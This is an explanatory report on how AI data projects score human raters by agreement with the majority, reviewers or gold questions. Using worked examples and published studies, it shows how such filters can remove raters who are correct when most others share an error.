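# Agreement-based filtering of raters and the removal of correct dissenters

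## Why raters are screened, and why agreement is not accuracy

Agreement-based filtering is a way to control the quality of the human judgments that developers use to train and test AI systems. A project scores each worker by how often their answers match the majority's or a reviewer's, then drops the low scorers or gives their answers less weight. This helps identify careless workers because people who read a question carefully tend to arrive at the same answer, while people who click at random do not. But when most of the careful workers make the same mistake, those who answered correctly score low on that question, and the project may remove them for it.

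### What raters do

A *rater*, also called an annotator, labeler or crowdworker, is a person who labels, scores or compares items. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating tasks from 1,603 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. In a third of the tasks from 2022 to 2025, raters chose from a fixed set of labels. In 29% they scored items on a scale, and in 14% they compared items and said which was better. In most of the rest, they marked passages or wrote text.

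A training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses raters' scores and comparisons. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a model to criticize computer code. The researchers sampled several critiques of the same piece of code, and contractors rated them. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjusted the first model until it produced critiques that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way.

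One answer from one person may be a slip, so projects often collect several answers per item and keep the most common one. If five raters are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, point out that this procedure assumes all raters are equally reliable and make errors at random. They also note that the money spent on each additional answer could have paid for labeling another item. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), major public preference datasets have either a single rater or one consensus label per example.

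### Why some raters have to go

A *spammer* is a rater who answers without attending to the item, either at random or by a fixed pattern. Raters who are paid by the item earn more by not reading. Counts of spammers are rare because most public datasets no longer contain their answers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and found two suitable for studying spammers. In a collection of ratings of harmful language, the creators had marked 19 of 123 raters (15%) as spammers. In a survey of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the figure was 40 of 207 (19%). Everyone in both datasets answered every item, so spammers supplied the same shares of the answers, which is too much for a project to ignore.

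Honest raters also make mistakes, because they get tired, hurry, or misunderstand the instructions. Wrong labels can end up in published datasets. TACRED is a widely used collection of sentences labeled for the relations between people and organizations. Its creators checked 300 examples and estimated that about 6.7% were wrong. Klie and colleagues report that researchers who later inspected the whole dataset put the figure at 23.9%.

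*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives reason to think that unreliable answers come from many raters, not just a few. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot responses, the median rater gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, the median rater did so on about a third. Dismissing the worst few raters would leave most of that inconsistency in place.

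### Agreement and accuracy

A project screens raters by checking their answers against a *reference answer*, which can be a majority vote, a reviewer's label, or the answer to a *gold question*. A gold question is an item mixed into the ordinary work whose answer was fixed in advance. A rater's *agreement score* is the share of their answers that match the reference answer or other raters' answers, sometimes corrected for chance matches. The project removes raters whose scores fall below a *removal threshold*.

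*Accuracy* is the share of a rater's answers that are correct. A project usually can't observe it, because it needs raters precisely when it doesn't already know the right answers. Gold questions come closest, but a person had to answer those too, and may have made the same mistake as the raters.

The agreement score therefore stands in for accuracy, and how well it does this depends on the kind of mistakes raters make. Errors are *independent* when one rater's mistake on an item doesn't make another rater's mistake more likely. For example, one person misreads a word and another clicks the wrong button. With enough votes, such mistakes cancel out. A *shared error* is a mistake that many raters make on the same item for the same reason, so more votes only reinforce the wrong answer. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) makes the same distinction for preference data, between random noise, which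 more votes can deal with, and errors caused by the question's framing or context, which more votes do little to fix. An item on which most raters give the same wrong answer is a *misleading item*.

Statisticians have long known that raters can agree and still be wrong. Klie and colleagues repeat the warning in their guide to good practice, where they say that agreement shows only that the rating process is reliable. Good labels require a reliable process, but such a process can still produce wrong labels. The guide also lists deviation from the majority as one way to identify raters to remove. Each piece of advice is reasonable on its own, but a project that removes raters for deviating without checking the labels by hand is treating agreement as accuracy.

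### A bug that most reviewers miss

McAleese and colleagues give an example of a coding answer whose flaw is easy to miss. The user wants a Python function that opens a file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checks whether the path starts with "/safedir". This works on the obvious inputs, but the path of a directory named "/safedir_private" also starts with those characters, so the function will open files there even though they are outside "/safedir".

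Suppose several raters judge whether this answer is correct. Most try one path inside the directory and one outside it, see the right behavior both times, and approve the answer. One rater has seen this kind of flaw before and marks the answer wrong. The majority vote becomes the reference answer, so that rater's score goes down. The rater is a *correct dissenter*, someone who disagrees with the reference answer and is right.

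A code review experiment shows how lopsided such a vote can be. *Less is More* (2022) tested developers on 160 lines of Java, written to register users on a website, with two security flaws planted in the code. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, a scrambling function that attackers have known how to defeat for years. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws. Of 33 developers who were not told to think about security, 7 reported the weak function and 1 reported the logged password.

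If the 33 developers in that study had voted on whether the code leaks passwords into the log, the majority answer would have been no, by 32 to 1, and the one developer who was right would have had the worst agreement score on the item. A larger panel would not have helped. Even for the easier flaw, which 21% of the group found, a panel of five such developers would report it by majority vote only about 7% of the time, less often than a single developer would.

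The reasons they gave afterwards explain why they made the same errors. Nine had been looking at something other than security, six had overlooked the relevant lines, and four said they lacked the knowledge. The one who found the logged password worked at a bank that warned its staff about this mistake. Instructions made a large difference. Among 41 developers who knew the review was about security, 25 found the weak function and 19 found the logged password. A majority vote in that group would have caught the weak function but missed the logged password. The wording of the instructions can therefore determine whether someone who spots a flaw counts as a dissenter.

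Asking raters how sure they are does not obviously help. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their reported confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Because average accuracy on the incorrect assertions was below half, some of them must have been accepted by most of the programmers who saw them.

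There is a hint of the same problem in OpenAI's training data. McAleese and colleagues took answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of them not about code, and had a critic model look for problems. When the model reported one, contractors read the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without a critique lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers only answers the model had flagged, and a critique may persuade a reader that there is a problem when there isn't. Still, some of those answers had serious faults that a second unaided rater would probably also have missed, leaving both raters in full agreement on a wrong rating.

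### Three kinds of dissent

When a rater departs from the majority, three quite different things may have happened.

The first possibility is *careless error*. The rater may have been tired or hurried, misread the instructions, or never looked at the item. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) describes momentary inattention and fatigue as sources of random disagreement, which filters exist to remove. But if the instructions are badly worded, many raters may misread them in the same way, leaving the careful reader in the minority.

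Raters may also have a *legitimate difference* on a question with no single right answer. In an example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one user wants a detailed reply and another finds it too long. Such differences are common in preference data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* reports that raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Many papers object to settling such differences by majority vote. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and argue that the field mistakes the variety of human experience for noise and picks raters by past accuracy, speed and low disagreement with others.

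This report is about the remaining possibility, a *correct minority* on a question that does have an answer. The path check is insecure whatever anyone prefers, and the password is in the log file. Disagreement is usually divided into error and legitimate variation, and this case fits awkwardly into that division because the majority has made the error.

Real items can mix all three. Two raters comparing a pair of coding answers may differ because one likes short code, because one was in a hurry, or because one noticed the bug, and the recorded choice looks the same in each case. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a test of whether a whole task behaves as though it had one shared truth or as though raters differed in a structured way. The test can help a project decide whether to combine votes at all, but it does not establish whether the shared answer is true.

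There is much more research on legitimate differences of opinion than on raters who are correct but in the minority, and it is only partly relevant to them. Fleisig and colleagues, for instance, found that common filters often remove raters who merely disagree, in datasets about harmful language and about workers' opinions of their jobs. This is good evidence that the filters respond to distance from other raters as well as to carelessness, and they would remove a correct dissenter for the same reason. But on matters of opinion nobody can show that the removed raters were right, so these studies can't be used to measure how much a filter reduces accuracy.

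### How common filtering and voting are

Two surveys of published research give a rough idea. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, about 300 of which used human raters. Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted tasks instead of papers, and included tasks in which people judge a model's output.

| Practice | How often reported | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Removing raters who repeatedly did poor work | 13% of papers | Klie and colleagues |
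| Dropping items because raters disagreed | 9% of papers | Klie and colleagues |
| Gold questions | 9% of papers | Klie and colleagues |
| Settling labels by majority vote | 34% of papers with labels to settle | Klie and colleagues |
| Any filtering after collection, of raters or of answers | 28.1% of tasks in 2018–21, 23.9% in 2022–25 | Kunilovskaya and colleagues |
| Settling labels by majority vote | 14.1% of tasks in 2018–21, 12.0% in 2022–25 | Kunilovskaya and colleagues |

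The two figures for majority voting differ mainly because the surveys divide by different totals. The total for the lower figure includes tasks with a single rater, which need no vote, and tasks in which researchers averaged the scores. Among dataset papers that named a method, voting was the usual choice, with 68 papers using it and 29 having a skilled person settle each item by hand. Of the papers with labels to settle, 46% did not make their method clear. Only 5 of the 2,667 tasks in the newer survey weighted votes by a rater's reliability or expertise.

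None of these numbers is the share of projects that remove raters for disagreeing. The 13% covers removal for any reason, including manual inspection. The newer survey's filtering category includes discarded answers as well as discarded raters, and the researchers found it hard to apply. Two human coders agreed 66% of the time, but corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The fall from 28.1% to 23.9% may also reflect a change in who does the work, since the share of tasks that used crowdworkers dropped from 47% to 25% over the same period. Well over half of the crowdworker tasks reported filtering or validating the answers.

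Some researchers may have filtered raters without reporting it, so the true rates are probably higher. Both surveys also cover only published NLP research. Most of the people who compare chatbot answers for RLHF work elsewhere, as paid raters in what *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) calls managed data production systems. Neither survey counts how many of these raters lose their work for disagreeing.

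## How raters are scored by agreement and removed

Projects that filter raters by agreement differ in how they compute the score and where they set the threshold. Some remove raters who fall below it, while others retrain them or give their answers less weight. A correct dissenter may keep or lose the job depending on these choices.

### Overlapping answers

A project can measure agreement only on items that more than one person has answered. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, had 15 workers judge each of 975 medical sentences at 5 cents a judgment, or 75 cents a sentence. Larger projects use fewer raters per item. Alim, Tamim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, had two raters mark each of 199,399 Bangla comments about the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh as positive, neutral or negative.

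The number of raters who label each item limits what the reference answer can be. Alim and colleagues had two raters per comment, so there was no majority when they disagreed. This happened for 21.6% of comments, which went to a senior validator. The project accepted any label that both raters gave, so if both made the same mistake, it became the final label unless it turned up in an audit of 2,000 comments at the end.

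### Scoring a rater

Suppose five raters judge whether ten coding answers are correct. Four answers are correct, four have obvious bugs, and two have a subtle flaw like the one in the "/safedir" path check. Three raters are generalists who catch the obvious bugs but miss the subtle flaws. One is a security specialist who gets all ten right. The last is a spammer who approves everything. The majority vote is right on eight answers and wrong on the two with subtle flaws.

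The simplest agreement score is the raw match with the majority:

$$m_i = \frac{\text{answers by rater } i \text{ that match the majority}}{\text{all answers by rater } i}$$

Each generalist scores 100%, the specialist 80% and the spammer 60%. Small panels inflate everyone's score slightly, because a rater's own vote helps form the majority. A project can avoid this by leaving out each rater's own vote when computing the reference answer for that rater.

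Raw match also rewards lucky guesses. If most answers are correct, someone who approves everything will match the majority most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement between two raters with what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each gave answers at random in their usual proportions. A generalist and the specialist agree on 8 of 10 answers. The generalist approves 60% of the answers and the specialist 40%, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and kappa is 0.32 / 0.52, or about 0.62. The spammer agrees with a generalist on 6 of 10, but chance agreement is also 0.6, so kappa is zero. Fleisig and colleagues score each rater by the average of that rater's kappas with all the other raters.

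For ratings on a scale, a project can measure how far a rater is from the others. Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *PhyGround*, asked people to score AI-generated videos from 1 to 5 on how well they obeyed the laws of physics, and used the scores to train an automatic judge. One of their quality checks was the mean deviation from peers:

$$d_i = \text{average of } |s_i - s_j|$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the scores that rater $i$ and another rater $j$ gave to the same video on the same dimension. The average runs over all such pairs. If the five code raters had given 4 points to each answer they approved and 2 to each one they rejected, the generalists' deviation would be 0.3, the specialist's 0.6 and the spammer's 0.9.

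CrowdTruth is a more elaborate method, whose designers wanted to avoid punishing workers for disagreeing about ambiguous items. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, define a worker quality score as the product of two kinds of agreement:

$$WQS(i) = WWA(i) \times WUA(i)$$

Worker-worker agreement (WWA) compares a worker with each other worker separately. Worker-unit agreement (WUA) compares the worker with everyone else's answers added together. A "unit" is an item. Leaving out a further weight for the answer options, the formulas are:

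$$WWA(i) = \frac{\sum_{j,u} \cos(i,j,u)\, WQS(j)\, UQS(u)}{\sum_{j,u} WQS(j)\, UQS(u)}$$

$$WUA(i) = \frac{\sum_{u} \cos(i,\text{rest},u)\, UQS(u)}{\sum_{u} UQS(u)}$$

The method represents each worker's answer as a row of zeros and ones, with a one for each option the worker chose, and uses the cosine to measure how similar two rows are. If each worker picks a single option, the cosine is 1 when two workers agree and 0 when they don't. The unit quality score, $UQS(u)$, is the average similarity between all pairs of workers on item $u$. Every quality score starts at 1, and the program recomputes the scores until they converge.

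On the first pass, the specialist matches each of the three generalists on 8 answers and the spammer on 4, which makes 28 matches out of 40, so WWA is 0.70. WUA is the average of the cosines for the ten answers. The cosine is 1 on the four answers that everyone approves. On the four obvious bugs, three of the other raters agree with the specialist and one doesn't, so the cosine is 3/√10, or about 0.95. On the two subtle flaws, nobody agrees with the specialist, so the cosine is 0. WUA is therefore 0.78, and the specialist's quality score is 0.70 × 0.78, or 0.55.

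| Rater | Answers right | Match with majority | Average kappa | Mean deviation | CrowdTruth, first pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each generalist | 8 of 10 | 100% | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.82 |
| Specialist | 10 of 10 | 80% | 0.46 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Spammer | 4 of 10 | 60% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.32 |

All four methods rank the spammer last, as intended, but they also rank the specialist, who is the most accurate rater, below the three raters who share a mistake. Chance correction helps expose the spammer but doesn't fix the specialist's low ranking.

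CrowdTruth's allowance for ambiguity helps a little. After the first pass, each disputed answer has a unit quality of 0.6 and each unanimous one has 1, so disagreements count for less. With the option weights held at 1, the specialist's score rises to 0.67 on the second pass and a generalist's to 0.90.

But the allowance shrinks as a mistake becomes more common. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* describes an item for which 19 of 20 workers choose the same label and one chooses another.

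According to that 2021 paper, the lone worker is penalized heavily because the high agreement makes the item look clear. By the formula above, 171 of the 190 pairs of workers agree, so the item's quality is 0.90 and the dissent counts at almost full weight. If the 20 workers had been confused and split evenly over ten labels, the quality would be about 0.05 and disagreement would count for little. The method therefore penalizes a dissenter heavily even when nearly everyone else has made the same mistake.

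### Reviewers and gold questions

A project can also check raters against a reviewer's answers or gold questions. The score is still the share of answers that match, but the reference no longer depends on the other raters' answers. If the gold answer is right, a specialist who disagrees with most raters can score higher than they do.

But a gold answer carries the errors of its source, whether that is an earlier majority vote or a single reviewer. Suppose a share $e$ of the gold answers is wrong, each question has two options, and a rater's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's. A rater with accuracy $a$ then has an expected score of

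$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 5 of 50 gold questions have wrong answers, a rater who answers all 50 correctly scores 90%. A rater who makes only the same 5 mistakes as the reviewer scores 100%. If the threshold is 95%, the project keeps the second rater and removes the first.

A wrong gold answer can also do more damage than a wrong majority vote on an ordinary item, because the project may show the same gold question to hundreds of raters. If a reviewer misses the flaw in the "/safedir" function and marks the function correct, every rater who spots the flaw fails that question.

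Expert review doesn't fully remove the crowd's influence on scores. For *VISJUDGE-BENCH*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 603 online workers score 3,090 charts and dashboards for accuracy, clarity and looks. Three experts then reviewed every item, starting from the workers' scores and corrections suggested by software. On average, the workers' scores were closer to the experts' scores (0.55 to 0.59 points away) than to the workers' own average (0.64 to 0.70 points). Xie, Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the expert scores represent the different raters well, but the experts' starting point explains some of that closeness.

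The same project used a safer check to catch inattentive workers. It showed them pairs of charts in which one was plainly better, such as a clean pie chart next to a very cluttered line chart. Questions this easy don't measure skill, but careful workers are unlikely to fail them, so they are unlikely to remove correct dissenters.

Good raters can also fail by chance. Alim and colleagues mixed in gold questions at a rate of 2%, or about 10 in a batch of 500 comments. A rater who gets 90% of such questions right will miss three or more out of ten about 7% of the time. A project that judged people on single batches would therefore stop good raters fairly often.

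### Choosing the threshold

The simplest threshold is a fixed number. Alim and colleagues admitted only raters who reached a kappa of 0.65 in a qualification round. All 14 scored between 0.66 and 0.81, so the rule excluded nobody. Alim and colleagues do not say whose answers the raters had to match.

In the ten-answer example, a cutoff of 0.65 on average kappa would keep the generalists, who score 0.654, and drop both the specialist and the spammer. If the project removed the spammer first and recalculated, the specialist would score 0.62 and still miss the cutoff.

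The effect of a fixed cutoff also depends on how a project calculates kappa. Alim and colleagues report that pairs of raters agreed on 78.4% of comments in the main task and that kappa was 0.73. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 78.4% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.66 if raters used the three labels in roughly the proportions of the final dataset.

Other projects compare each rater with the rest of the pool. Rudinger, White and Van Durme (2018), in *Neural models of factuality*, asked 32 workers on Mechanical Turk whether events mentioned in sentences had happened, with two workers judging each event. They fitted a regression that predicted whether two workers' answers would match, with a separate term for each worker to estimate how readily that worker matched others, taking into account who the others were. They converted these estimates to z-scores, which measure distance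 from the average in standard deviations, and removed anyone below −2. They applied a similar rule to the workers' ratings of their own confidence.

One worker fell below the cutoff, for low agreement about whether events had happened, and the dataset lost 4,179 annotations, about a tenth of the new ones and more than three times the average worker's contribution. The worker may well have been careless, but the rule would often remove someone even if every worker were careful. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of them fall below −2, so among 32 workers there is roughly an even chance that at least one will.

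For an earlier version of CrowdTruth, Dumitrache and colleagues marked workers as spammers if their agreement scores fell outside the standard deviation for the task. They wanted to find people who constantly disagreed, not to punish departures from the majority, and they checked a sample of the results by hand. In the ten-answer example, the average worker-worker agreement is 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.12, so the rule drops the spammer, at 0.55, and keeps the specialist, at 0.70. But if the project runs the rule again on the remaining four workers, the average is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.06, so the rule drops the specialist, now at 0.80. Fleisig and colleagues test another relative rule, which ranks the raters and removes a set number from the bottom, however good they are.

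Yeh, Loni and colleagues (2019), in *DpgMedia2019*, chose their threshold by looking at the agreement it would produce. They had asked subscribers to Dutch newspapers how partisan various articles were. Lacking gold answers, they scored each reader on written comments instead:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{(t_i+1)^2}{N_i}$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of articles the reader rated and $t_i$ the number of usable comments. Someone who rated ten articles and wrote nothing useful scores 0.1, and someone who wrote four useful comments scores 2.5. The formula doesn't use agreement, but the researchers chose the cutoff based on the Krippendorff's alpha of the answers that would remain. Alpha measures agreement, as kappa does, but works for any number of raters.

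The score has a flaw because the comment box asked only readers who found an article biased to name whom it favored or opposed. A careful reader who judged ten articles to be neutral had nothing to write there and would have received the same 0.1 as someone who didn't bother to comment. Neutral judgments were common, since more than half of all ratings were "non-partisan".

Picking the cutoff by agreement has a more general problem: a project can raise agreement by removing anyone who disagrees. In the ten-answer example, average kappa across all pairs of raters is 0.48. Removing the spammer raises it to 0.81, and removing the specialist too raises it to a perfect 1, but the majority vote gets the same two answers wrong in all three cases. In the newspaper data, all the filtering raised alpha only from 0.142 to 0.180, which is still not far above chance.

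Some selection happens before raters see any items. Xie and colleagues accepted only workers whose previous clients had approved at least 97% of their work. If some of those clients rejected answers for differing from the majority, this requirement may have excluded correct dissenters.

### Requiring other signs of carelessness

Lin and colleagues treated disagreement more cautiously. They recruited 459 raters through universities, many of whom took part for optional course credit, and kept 352. The other 107 had supplied 1,220 of the 5,796 completed video ratings.

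The researchers looked for warning signs, checking whether a rater gave almost the same score throughout or copied one score across all the dimensions of a video. They also measured each rater's mean deviation from peers and treated anything above 1.8 points, about twice the typical figure, as extreme. Finally, they recorded how long raters stayed on the page and whether they played the videos.

An extreme deviation could lead to removal only if it came with another sign, such as a median time under 30 seconds, unplayed videos or many copied scores, because honest raters can be stricter or more lenient than others. This protects most correct dissenters well. Someone who notices that a shadow points the wrong way will score the shadow lower than other raters do, but has presumably watched the video. An expert who works quickly is less safe, since a short median time and a large deviation could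 together be enough for removal.

The largest group of removed raters had given constant or nearly constant scores. The paper calls its four signals independent, but a person who gives every video the same score shows the first two, so one habit can count as two signals. This does little harm here, because constant scores are useless for telling good videos from bad ones. The paper doesn't report how many raters were removed at least partly for disagreement.

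### Retraining, relabeling and down-weighting

Removing raters leaves gaps in the data. In PhyGround, all 2,000 videos had at least two raters before the removals, and 1,831 did afterwards. In Rudinger and colleagues' dataset, each event that the removed worker had judged had only one answer left, with no other to check it against.

Alim and colleagues paused raters instead of dismissing them. When a rater's agreement on the gold questions fell below the required level, the team retrained them on the relevant kinds of ambiguous comment and made them qualify again. The team also reviewed the affected batches and relabeled them where necessary. Pausing raters is kinder than removing them and keeps people who know the task. But if the gold answer is wrong, retraining teaches a correct dissenter to give the wrong answer, and relabeling may replace correct answers.

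Down-weighting keeps everyone's answers but counts some for less. Statistical models such as Dawid–Skene and MACE estimate how reliable each rater is and use the estimates when they combine votes. CrowdTruth does something similar with its quality scores. It computes the support for an answer as

$$\text{support} = \frac{\text{sum of } WQS \text{ for workers who chose the answer}}{\text{sum of } WQS \text{ for all workers on the item}}$$

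Weighting votes by the first-pass scores in the table raises support for the right answer on the four obvious bugs from an unweighted 80% to 90%, because the spammer now counts for less. On the two subtle flaws, it lowers support for the right answer from 20% to 16%. The weighting makes the majority label look more certain whether or not that label is right.

### Dropping items or single ratings

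Some projects keep the raters and remove the items they disagree about. A dissenter then loses one answer instead of all their work, but the dataset may lose the items where somebody noticed a problem.

Besides removing readers, Yeh and colleagues discarded articles that had fewer than three ratings, that at least half of the readers called impossible to decide, or that had no majority label. They kept 766 of the 1,536 articles for which they had collected ratings. The paper does not report how many readers they removed using the reliability score.

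Xie and colleagues checked individual scores. Three workers rated each chart on six dimensions, and software flagged any score more than 2 points from the average of the other two. It also flagged workers who gave all six dimensions the same score, and charts where two overall ratings were close together and the third was an outlier. The experts then adjusted scores on particular dimensions for 16% of the charts, removed suspiciously uniform ratings for 7%, removed an outlying overall rating for 4%, and kept all the original ratings for the other 73%.

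Data fidelity, the dimension that covers misleading axes, was the second most frequently adjusted of the six. If a bar chart's axis starts at 90 instead of zero, small differences look large. Two workers might miss this and give the chart 5 for fidelity, while a third notices and gives it 2. The software would flag the 2. An expert who looks at the axis could keep that score, but applying the rule automatically would delete the only correct score and record a perfect 5.

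## When agreement ranks raters correctly and when it reverses the ranking

In the ten-answer example, every scoring method ranked the most accurate rater below three people who shared a mistake. That isn't the usual outcome. When raters make mistakes independently, the more accurate ones also agree more with everyone else, so a project that drops its lowest scorers mostly drops people whose work is poor.

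### Why accurate raters tend to agree

Take a set of yes/no items. Suppose a rater is right with probability $p$ and the other raters are right with probability $m$ on average. Two raters give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the rater's expected agreement with a randomly chosen colleague is

$$A = pm + (1-p)(1-m) = (1-m) + (2m-1)\,p$$

Each extra point of accuracy adds $2m-1$ points of agreement, where $m$ is the colleagues' accuracy. If the colleagues are right 80% of the time, a rater who is right 90% of the time agrees with them on 74% of items, one who is right 60% of the time on 56%, and one who flips a coin on 50%. These differences shrink as $m$ falls toward 0.5, where every rater scores 50% and agreement can't rank them. Below 0.5, the ranking reverses. Among colleagues who are right only 40% of the time, the 90% rater agrees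 on 42% of items and the 60% rater on 48%.

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, prove the result for a whole pool of $N$ people. They score each person by their average agreement with each of the others, and show that the expected scores of any two people, $i$ and $j$, differ by

$$E(\bar S_j) - E(\bar S_i) = (p_j - p_i)\cdot\frac{N-2}{N-1}\cdot(2\bar p - 1)$$

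Here $\bar p$ is the mean accuracy of everyone except $i$ and $j$. The fraction in the middle appears because the agreement between $i$ and $j$ counts equally toward both scores and cancels out. So if the rest of the pool is right more often than not, the more accurate of the two has the higher expected score. A project can use this without knowing any correct answers. It only has to assume that its raters are more accurate than chance on average, which is a modest assumption if they can read the instructions.

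The proof assumes that people err independently, and it applies to expected scores, which actual scores approach only over many items. Kurvers and colleagues ran simulations that relaxed both conditions. They drew groups of ten people from a wide range of accuracy distributions and gave them 10, 25 or 100 cases. To make the answers depend on each other, they picked one person as an opinion leader and rearranged everyone else's right and wrong answers to coincide with the leader's, without changing anyone's total. They tested zero, medium and maximum dependence, and repeated each combination 2,500 times. When average accuracy was above 0.5, agreement and accuracy were positively correlated in almost every setting. The correlation was weaker with fewer cases and with more dependence, and the only exceptions combined very few cases with maximum dependence.

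They then tested the idea on four existing datasets with known answers. The last column gives the rank correlation between a person's average agreement with the others and that person's accuracy, where 1 would mean the two rankings are identical.

| Task | People | Cases | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting breast cancer in mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Detecting melanoma in skin images | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
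| Forecasting geopolitical events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Saying which of two US cities is larger | 99 students | 1,000 | 0.84 |

These are strong results for a score that is so easy to compute. The score also predicted accuracy when the researchers scored people on some cases and measured their accuracy on others. Around 20 to 30 cases were enough to identify both strong and weak performers. Groups of three people who agreed with each other more also made better majority decisions.

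The method worked on these datasets because the best workers gave similar answers, while the worst workers' answers resembled nobody else's, including each other's. Meir, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery*, call this the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's opening line about happy and unhappy families. They weighted each worker's answers by that worker's average similarity to the others. In samples of ten workers and 15 questions, the weighted vote matched or beat a plain vote on all 13 real multiple-choice datasets.

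Good evidence also supports using the majority vote as a reference answer. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018) took 13 specialists' readings of 300 spine X-rays and drew 250 random groups each of three, five, seven and nine specialists. In every group, the majority vote scored higher than the average member on a measure that combines abnormalities caught with healthy spines cleared. A rater who disagrees with such a majority is usually wrong.

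### A worked example

Now suppose the weaker raters all fail in the same way. A project has 100 raters, who each answer the same 1,000 yes/no items. Every rater is right 95% of the time on the 800 ordinary items. The other 200 items are misleading. They could be pieces of code with the same flaw as the "/safedir" path check.

Seventy of the raters are *typical raters*, who are right on only 10% of the misleading items. The other thirty are *careful raters*, who are right on 90% of them. Overall accuracy is

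$$\text{typical: } 0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.78$$

$$\text{careful: } 0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.90 = 0.94$$

On an ordinary item about 95 of the 100 raters give the right answer, so the majority is right. On a misleading item about 7 typical raters and 27 careful ones do, which makes 34, so the majority is wrong. It is wrong on practically all 200, because the count rarely strays more than a few votes from 34. A rater who matches the majority on a misleading item has therefore given the wrong answer. Agreement with the majority is

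$$\text{typical: } 0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.90 = 0.94$$

$$\text{careful: } 0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.78$$

The two groups' scores have swapped. With a removal threshold of 0.85, the project removes all thirty careful raters and keeps all seventy typical ones. Chance has little effect on this result, because a rater's score over 1,000 items varies by less than one percentage point around these values. If the project had scored each rater on only 50 items, 10 of them misleading, the threshold would still remove about 99% of the careful raters and about 1% of the typical ones.

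Whether filtering removes careful raters depends heavily on the threshold. A spammer who flips a coin agrees with the majority on about 50% of items, so a threshold of 65% would remove the spammer and keep every careful rater. But someone setting the threshold from the project's own scores would have little reason to choose 65%. They would see seventy raters near 94% and thirty near 78%, and the lower group would look like the problem.

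Relative rules are more likely to remove careful raters when there are fewer of them. In a pool with just these two groups, a careful rater's score is about 1.5 standard deviations below the average. The one-standard-deviation rule that Dumitrache and colleagues used would remove that rater, but Rudinger and colleagues' cutoff of two would not. If the pool had only 15 careful raters, they would be about 2.4 standard deviations below the average, and both rules would remove them.

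### Agreement rises while accuracy falls

Removing the careful raters improves the project's quality figures. Two raters picked at random agree on an ordinary item with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. On a misleading item, two raters from the same group agree with probability 0.82, and a typical and a careful rater agree with probability 0.18. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 2,100 are mixed, so average agreement on misleading items is about 0.55. After the removals, no mixed pairs remain and the average rises to 0.82.

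| | All 100 raters | The 70 who remain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 82.8% | 78.0% |
| Two random raters agree | 83.4% | 88.8% |
| They agree and are right | 74.5% | 72.4% |
| They agree and are wrong | 8.9% | 16.4% |

The filter raises pairwise agreement from about 0.83 to 0.89 but lowers mean accuracy from 0.83 to 0.78. All of the gain in agreement comes from raters being wrong together, which happens almost twice as often as before, while they are right together slightly less often. The share of agreed answers that are wrong rises from about 11% to about 18%.

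Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study this problem for language models that check each other's work. They call it false agreement when two models both accept the same false claim, and they split its rate into two parts. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors, then

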